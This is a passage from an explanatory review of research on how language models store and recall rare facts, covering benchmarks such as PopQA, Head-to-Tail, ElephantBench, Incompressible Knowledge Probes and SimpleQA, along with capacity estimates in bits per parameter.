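Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, but the gains were slow. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people or a strong system that looks up documents. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Both estimates extend far beyond the model sizes tested and assume that nothing else about training changes.

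### PopQA: popularity measured by page views

Researchers can count documents only if they have the training text, and OpenAI has not released GPT-3's. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated how often people write about a subject from the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,267 questions. They randomly sampled triples from 16 Wikidata relations and turned them into questions with one template per relation, such as "Who was the director of ___?" An answer counts as correct if it contains any of the objects that Wikidata lists.

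The strongest model, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters answered 25% correctly. Both did better on popular subjects. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of the subject's page views was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo, which missed many of the popular facts too.

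The effect of popularity varied by relation. Accuracy on questions about a film's director rose steadily with page views. Accuracy on questions about which country a place is in was high throughout and showed no such trend, probably because a model can often guess the country from the place's name, as BERT did on LAMA. When asked what colour something is, models often gave the most common answer, red. An average over all 16 relations therefore includes many guesses, especially on obscure subjects.

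On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with six billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that greater size mostly improves knowledge of popular subjects. But Kandpal and colleagues, in concurrent work, called size "highly beneficial" for rare facts. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as rare. A fact that someone has searched for on the web and that has 99 relevant documents is less obscure than much of Wikidata. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. They also found that the benefit of size depended on how common a fact was, as the larger models did better on PopQA mainly when the subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages.

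Mallen and colleagues also tried giving the models a paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia. With one retrieval program, Contriever, davinci-003's accuracy rose seven percentage points, because it got 17% of the questions right only with the paragraph and 10% right only without it. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped but only 14% of the cases where it hurt, so most of the harm came from paragraphs that lacked the answer.

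Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with retrieval beat davinci-003 without it. On popular subjects, davinci-003 did as well or better without retrieval. The researchers therefore set a page-view threshold for each relation. They gave davinci-003 Wikipedia text for subjects below the threshold and had it write its own background text before answering questions about the rest. This combination reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best method that handled every question the same way.

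Newer models show the same general pattern, with exceptions. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) divides PopQA into four equal groups by page views. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored lowest on the second group, at 27%, rather than on the rarest. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout produced under 9% in every group.

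*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes extra training that rewarded six small models according to evidence in a body of text. Their PopQA accuracy rose by 12 points on the most popular quarter of the questions and by 7 points on the least popular quarter. Some of these gains may come from facts the models had already stored but were not producing. Results from WikiProfile, a later benchmark, suggest that models often store rare facts but fail to produce them.

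### Popular and obscure entities in different domains

PopQA's questions all come from one general source, while *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares domains using 18,171 questions written from several databases. The film questions come from IMDb, the book questions from Goodreads, the academic questions from two databases of research papers, and the general questions from DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia.

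The researchers ranked the entities of each type by popularity, measured by votes or views where possible and otherwise by the number of facts or publications. They then divided each ranking into three parts, from most to least popular, called the head, torso and tail. Each part holds a third of the total popularity. On IMDb, the head contains 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million.

Models could reply "unsure". GPT-4 answered 31% of the questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. LLaMA with 33 billion parameters almost never declined. It answered 18% correctly and 80% incorrectly. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

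| Domain | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Academic | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| General | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| All | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |

Popularity made a large difference for films, but for books there was almost no difference between the head and the torso. GPT-4 did badly on academic questions even in the head. However, "head" means something different in each domain. The academic head includes 1.8 million articles, most of which are surely far less famous than any of IMDb's top 767 titles.

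Sun and colleagues drew equal numbers of questions from the head, torso and tail, which also affects the overall scores. GPT-4 averaged 42% on films, but over 98% of IMDb's entries are in the tail, so it would have scored close to 11% on a random sample of them.

A model can mistake an obscure entity for a famous one. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Size alone did not solve the problem here either, since LLaMA did no better with 65 billion parameters than with 33 billion. More recent models know more, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialist and cultural facts.

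### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". A service called SourceVerify compared each reference with online catalogues, and an LLM judge decided whether it was relevant to the topic. The quality score multiplies the two results, so an invented paper and a real but irrelevant one both score zero. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted this formula:

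quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

For a model with eight billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.12. Making the model ten times larger raises this to 0.37, while having ten times as many works on the topic raises it only to 0.17. By this formula, increasing model size tenfold improves quality more than increasing the number of works a thousandfold.

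Smith and colleagues based the formula on superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so they overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent mentions strengthen a concept's signal and a larger network has less interference, so recall should depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. The researchers say their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

The sigmoid has three regimes. In the lowest, models mostly fill in a template. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could confirm 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

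In the range where the quality of generated references improves, it rises almost linearly with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. Many references in this range are real papers with a wrong year, author or journal. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 72% of those from the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model also recalled less-cited papers, with a median of 806 citations compared with 2,419 for the smaller one.

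Scores level off near a ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the ceiling may be higher than those three scores indicate.

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. For example, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.32, while the Qwen3 version of the same size scored 0.05. Scoring errors seem to matter less, because the fit was almost the same when the researchers checked only whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper.

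A topic with more works in OpenAlex probably appears more often in the training text, but it also offers more correct answers. A model that must list ten references on a topic with only 32 works has few to choose from. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't separate these two effects. They also disclose that Smith co-founded SourceVerify, which is why the other four authors ran the comparison with human ratings. In that comparison, SourceVerify never accepted an invented reference but missed some real ones.

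DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, the topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although the rounded values in the paper give about 33 trillion. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than the 10¹⁸ that Kandpal and colleagues calculated. The two tests are very different, since a model that lists references can choose the papers it recalls best, whereas a quiz question requires one particular fact. Neither group's estimate is a reliable guide to the size a model would need for rare facts in general. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relation between size and recall in reverse, estimating a model's size from the facts it can recall.

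### Rare facts on which sources disagree

All these tests assume that each question has a settled answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a benchmark of 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. One is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which is August 26, 1910 on one website and August 27 on another.

The researchers looked for such cases in web pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training data. A language model picked out pairs of contradictory pages, and another wrote the questions. The researchers kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it. Recall fails if the model gives a wrong answer or none of the listed ones. Otherwise, it is complete if the model gives every listed answer and partial if it gives only some.

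Of 32 models, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best, with 52.4% of its answers complete, 45.3% partial and 2.4% failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each had about 50% complete. Larger models did much better. Between the Qwen3.5 models with two billion and 397 billion parameters, failures fell from 81% to 9%, but partial answers rose from 17% to 59%. The larger model had learned one account of many more facts without learning the other. Reasoning in writing before answering raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

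Pan and colleagues also counted the pages that supported each account. When more pages supported the more common account, models failed less often but gave partial answers more often. When more pages supported the less common one, they gave complete answers more often. The counts come from a public collection rather than the models' own training data, so the link is only a correlation. Averaged over the models, complete recall was 39% for people, organizations and events, but only 12% for government and civic affairs and 6% for consumer products.

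A failure rate of 2% does not mean that the best models know nearly all rare facts. The questions come from obscure pages, but both answers had to have support elsewhere, for example on Wikipedia, and Mother Teresa's birth date is not obscure. A partial answer also doesn't always indicate missing knowledge. Biographies generally say that Mother Teresa was born on August 26 and baptized on August 27, so a model that gives only the 26th is probably correct, but ElephantBench scores its answer as incomplete.

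### How well page views and document counts measure exposure

PopQA uses page views as an indicator of how much a model has read about a subject. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with how often entities are mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo. They sampled entities of five types from Wikidata and kept the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned of each type. The average rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.76 across all 2,000 entities, but 0.41 among the most mentioned and 0.10 among the least mentioned.

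All three correlations depend on which entities were chosen. Including both very common and very rare entities raises the overall correlation, while the narrower range within each group lowers the correlation for that group. The narrow range is probably not the only reason for the low correlation among rare entities, because OLMo's own judgments of which of two entities was more popular matched the counts better for that group, at about 0.3. The low correlation is a problem for PopQA, which was meant to study rare entities. Page views seem good enough to separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but not to rank obscure subjects against each other.

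Other checks give widely different correlations. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often names appear in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name, though that probability also depends on how common the words in the name are. *KGHaluBench* (2026) therefore combines page views with other signs of popularity, such as links and the length of the Wikipedia article.

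Page views also change over time, as Mallen and colleagues point out, and they are counted for the subject rather than for each fact about it. Questions about who directed a film and who wrote its screenplay therefore get the same number, even if people write about the director far more often.

Document counts avoid this problem by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. On PopQA, Gottesman and colleagues found that such counts predicted their model's accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. They had marked every mention of an entity in their training text, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. A simple text search would miss the indirect mentions, and a search for "Buffalo" would also return pages about the city and the animal.

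When a model's training data are secret, researchers can count documents in a public collection instead. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that their counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another. But developers often repeat sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, in training data, and a count of the original documents does not include the repeats.

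Even an exact count would not show what a model learned from each document. The LMEnt models learned frequent facts more often, but also forgot them more often between stages of training. For the most frequent facts, they also answered correctly more often when the training text gave both entities' full names. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models that learned facts from text repeatedly placing two names together gave the answer almost the same probability in a negated sentence as in a true one. Similarly, BERT had often given the same answer to both on LAMA.

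## Incompressible Knowledge Probes: how many facts fit in a model

PopQA and similar tests measure what share of a chosen set of facts a model can produce, but not how many facts it has stored in total. Nobody can ask a model every possible question, so some researchers have trained small models on facts whose information content they know exactly, to find out how much information each parameter can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a benchmark from April 2026, instead estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it gets right.

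### Counting knowledge in bits

One bit is the information it takes to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. If a university's founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and choosing the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512.

Bits also measure partial knowledge. A model that gives the right answer a probability of *p* lacks −log₂ *p* bits. If it gives the right founding year a probability of one quarter, it lacks two bits and has stored about seven of the nine bits.

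### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. For each person, a program chose at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns, which comes to 47.6 bits of information per person. Each person also had a work city, but this added no information because the employer determined it.

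The researchers turned these facts into short English biographies and trained models from scratch on nothing else. The models had a slightly modified version of the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and between one million and half a billion parameters. Each fact came up 1,000 times, usually in different wording. The researchers then calculated how many bits each model had stored per parameter:

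*R* = [*N* log₂(*N*₀ / exp *p*₁) + *N* log₂(*S*₀ / exp *p*₂)] / *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ is the number of names the program could produce (160 million), *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *P* is the number of parameters. The losses *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the attributes. The formula leaves out the loss on other words, such as "received mentorship and guidance", because predicting them takes no knowledge of the person.

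A model that has learned every attribute has a *p*₂ of zero and is credited with the full 47.6 bits per person. It is also credited for learning which names occur in the data. With ten million people, one in 16 possible names occurs, which adds four bits per person. The ten million biographies therefore contain about 516 million bits.

At every size, the best models stored at least two bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At two bits per parameter, storing the facts about the ten million people takes a model with about 258 million parameters. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. Depth and width made little difference. Even removing the feed-forward layers, which many researchers consider the main store of facts, did not lower the number of bits stored per parameter.

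Other changes did lower it, as the table shows. Some values in the table are the basic figure divided by the loss that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, Llama or Mistral design | about 0.8 |
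| 100 exposures, seven eighths of the text junk | about 0.05 |
| 100 exposures, same junk, marker before the useful text | about 0.5 |

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw most of them less than once and learned almost nothing about them. The junk still cut what the model learned about the useful people by a factor of 20. More training made up for much of this loss. With 1,000 exposures and the same share of junk, the model stored only 1.3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. The marker was a single token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a website's name before its text could help a real model in the same way.

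These figures measure how much the models stored. To measure recall, the researchers trained them further on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could recall nearly everything they had stored, except for those filled to capacity, which recalled about a sixth less. This result depended on training with varied wordings of each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that a model trained on only one wording of each biography can reproduce the text but can answer almost no questions about it.

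### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. No token helps predict another, so each carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. They increased the number of strings until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

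This figure includes more than facts. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which a model shortens the description of its training data, including slight improvements in the odds of a token that it would still get wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li count only what a model has learned about particular people, although their models also had to learn English sentences and connect each name with its facts across many wordings. Morris and colleagues also repeated their random strings far more often. About 35,000 strings fill a seven-million-parameter model, which would see each one more than 50,000 times at the training length they used.

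Allen-Zhu and Li derived the lower figure from the loss, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made by rounding parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li used rounding only to see how much the models would forget. The figure changes again with other data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter.

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate what a model retains about particular passages from the general patterns it has learned. They compare the model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text, and count only the information that the reference model lacks. Dante's birthplace would mostly count as a general pattern, because the reference model would have learned it too, so the amount memorized from ordinary text is not a count of facts either. As the training text increased,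 this amount rose until the model reached its capacity. With still more text, the model retained less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones.

### From bits to facts

At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters has room for 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their estimate is a rough guess, and it implies that the two sources, which they put at about 20.5 billion words, contain under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

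Dividing 14 billion bits by the nine bits in a founding year gives almost 1.6 billion founding years. A real model would hold far fewer. The nine bits cover only the year, and the model also has to store which institution it belongs to. Names took few bits in the invented biographies because the program built them from short lists, but real names are more varied. The two-bit figure also requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact and text with little junk, while a real model's training text contains a lot of junk and rarely mentions most institutions. A real model also uses the same parameters for grammar, reasoning and code. The count would rise somewhat because founding years are not evenly spread over the centuries, so an average year takes somewhat less than nine bits.

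Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts directly. They trained models on a table of Chinese companies, with facts such as a company's founding date or legal representative. A model's capacity was the largest number of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, following a curve that levels off at around 1,000 passes:

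*C* = *C*\* − α exp(−β × passes)

Here *C*\* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorize anything to this standard.

Lu and colleagues found the same linear relation with facts from Wikidata. They estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. This extrapolates to more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model they trained, which had about 300 million such parameters. Models with a trillion parameters now exist, but developers don't normally train them on Wikidata 100 times. At the same ratio, a seven-billion-parameter model would hold about 105 million triples, a fifteenth of the 1.6 billion that the simple division gives.

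Facts that a person could infer from other facts also take up space in a model. Lu and colleagues trained models to name a company's legal representative and, in reverse, to name the company from the representative. Learning both directions of the same facts was about as hard as learning two unrelated sets. The same was true of companies' longitudes and the differences between them, even though the differences can be calculated from the longitudes. The models saved space only when two attributes of the same company were correlated, such as its type and the code for that type.

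In *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on a large set of triples. They found that medium-sized models could store many of the facts and answer ordinary questions about them, but were weaker at inferring new facts. If a model can't reliably infer a fact from others, it has to store that fact separately.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

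Most companies no longer publish the size of their best models. Outsiders usually estimate it from a model's speed and price, but both also depend on hardware and profit margins. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, created Incompressible Knowledge Probes as an alternative. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure college by reasoning, so it must have stored the year to answer reliably. A model that has stored more such facts probably has more parameters.

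The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from universal to extremely obscure. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, 345 are about computer scientists, GPT-5 wrote 401, and 97 were written by hand or came from earlier versions. About 82% of GPT-5's candidates fell in the two easiest tiers even when Bojie Li asked for harder ones, since a model can only write questions about facts it has stored. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). For a computer scientist, the model must give the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The field alone earns half credit.

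Bojie Li sorted the questions into tiers by testing them on six models of increasing capability, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second does not. The hardest tier contains questions that all six missed. Li removed about 15% of the candidate questions as probably ambiguous because a weaker model answered them and a stronger one missed them. This also removes evidence against a link between size and knowledge, so part of the link may come from the selection. Li also removed questions whose answers a model could calculate, as well as questions about researchers with very common names and about machine learning researchers, whom models know unusually well.

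The current version of the paper uses 1,311 of the questions. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, Bojie Li fitted this line:

accuracy = 0.159 log₁₀ *N* + 0.242

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Solving for *N* gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

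The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. It is wide because accuracy changes so slowly with size that an eight-point error in accuracy changes the size estimate threefold. When Bojie Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Only a few of the 93 models have a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models are less certain than the interval suggests.

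These estimates depend on the fitted line, and therefore on the assumption that closed models learned from similar text to the open ones and answer questions in a similar way. The paper presents the estimates as following from the limit on bits per parameter, but that limit contributes very little to them, because the answers to all 1,400 questions, at nine bits each, would fit into 6,300 parameters.

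### How scoring and refusals change the estimates

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two problems. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model's score in a hard tier could fall below zero. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot, and it flattened the fitted line, which gives higher estimates for the best models.

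Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about researchers who share a name with someone else. Another was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys have changed the answer. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They don't consider this estimate reliable either, and take the change as evidence of how much the method depends on such choices.

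Bojie Li replied that software agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review, and agreed that "it cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the combination of scoring rules and reference models.

The current version therefore drops the penalty, so no score can fall below zero. It also removes 89 ambiguous or wrong questions, which changed the estimates for individual leading models by less than 5%. The scoring rule affects the estimates much more. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which seldom declines to answer, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The line fits the open models about equally well under either rule,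 so the fit can't be used to decide which rule gives better estimates.

Without a penalty, a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. On the fitted line, these scores would imply that the newer model is less than a twentieth the size of the older one. It is much more likely that Anthropic trained the newer model to decline when unsure. For such models, a low estimate is weak evidence that they have stored few facts.

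Thinking, the intermediate text that some models generate before the final answer, can also change a model's score without changing its parameters. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, enough to make it look about twelve times as large.

### What training data add to the score

Two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on different amounts of text about the test's subjects. The fitted line gives an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes these two errors mainly to training after pre-training, but differences in pre-training text could cause similar errors.

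The choice of subjects makes this problem worse. In the three hardest tiers, 259 of the 600 questions are about computer scientists, so a developer that trains on more computing text could appear to have a larger model. Within computing, models recognized an average of 44% of the researchers in programming languages but 18% of those in computer architecture, although the architecture researchers had more citations on average.

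On Wikidata questions about founding years, models did about 20 percentage points better on journals, and 31 points worse on towns and other places, than expected from the number of Wikipedia editions covering each entity. Bojie Li's explanation is that citations constantly mention journals together with publication years, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

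### Total and active parameters

Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many parallel networks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them to process each token. A model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are only those used for a given token. Using only a few experts at a time greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model, but it raises the question of whether the total or the active parameter count limits how many facts the model can hold.

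For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap is a statistical artifact, because the active counts mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range limits how much variation they can explain. The gap was much smaller for the typical error in estimating a model's size, which in the first version of the paper was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones.

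Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is better evidence because they controlled the training data. They built models with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If only active parameters could store facts, capacity should have fallen about elevenfold, but it fell by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 with 100. Nearly all the experts' parameters were therefore available for storing facts, which makes sense if the router sends questions about different subjects to different experts.

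### Whether facts have become cheaper to store

On many benchmarks, newer models match much larger older ones. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a "Densing Law" to describe this trend. They divide the size a reference model would need to get the same score as a given model by that model's actual size, and hold that this ratio doubles about every three and a half months. Bojie Li argues that the law applies to skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, but not to facts, which a model has to store one by one.

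To test this, Bojie Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how accuracy changed with release date among models of the same size. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Published scores on other tests show that models of a given size have improved faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. They gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They gained 0.6 points a month on MMLU and 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, though the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models.

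Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with controls for developer and model family, without the thinking versions, and with and without the scoring error. The monthly change stayed close to zero each time, which makes this result much more solid than the size estimates. They add that it does not refute the Densing Law in general, which was never about recalling facts. They also have doubts about the law itself, because small models may have improved partly because developers used more and more computing power to train them.

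The data rule out a doubling of effective model size every few months, but not slower progress. At the upper end of the confidence interval, accuracy would rise by four points a year, equivalent to doubling a model's effective size about every 14 months. If newer open models decline more questions, as newer Claude models do, the test would understate the improvement.

The limit on bits per parameter also doesn't explain why there has been so little progress. It would explain this only if models already stored as much as they could, and the usual reason a model doesn't know a rare fact is probably that it saw the fact too few times in training. Developers could repeat rare facts more often, as Lu and colleagues suggest, and a model of the same size might then know more of them.

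## SimpleQA: short questions chosen because models failed them

By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy to separate the best models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder closed-book test from OpenAI. It has 4,326 questions with one short answer each, and OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of its own models had got it wrong. Google later published a cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, and a separate test, FACTS Parametric, whose questions were also chosen because models failed them.

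### How OpenAI chose the questions

People OpenAI calls "AI trainers" wrote the questions. A typical one is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, but they could ask which city the couple met in. Questions about a television series usually had to name the season.

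The trainer gave a web page that supported the answer, then reviewed four attempts at the question by OpenAI models. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the work, the four attempts came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, OpenAI used GPT-3.5 for one of the four, which let in some easier questions so that the test would also be informative about small models.

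A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or might change, or if all the supporting pages came from the same website. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and 56 of those answers did not match the official ones. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and attributed half to the trainer or the grading program and the other 28 to the questions, so they estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. For example, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

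### Three grades and a combined score

An LLM judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect, even if it is hedged. A reply of "I don't know" or a suggestion to search the web is graded not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

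They report accuracy and also attempted accuracy, which is the share of attempted questions that the model got right. The F-score combines the two as their harmonic mean. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, this works out to:

*F* = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

A model that attempts every question has an F-score equal to its accuracy. If two models answer the same number of questions correctly, the one that declines more of the rest gets a higher F-score. The table shows some scores from 2024, in percent.

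| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct answers was nine points lower than GPT-4o's, but its F-score was only about three points lower because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

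The F-score still rewards some guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of being right on a question that it would otherwise decline. Attempting it adds 1 to *A* and, on average, *p* to *C*, so the F-score rises whenever *p* is greater than *F*/2. At an F-score of 35%, guessing helps whenever *p* is above 17.5%. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would remove this incentive, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. A later test, AA-Omniscience, does penalize wrong answers.

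### Two tests of calibration

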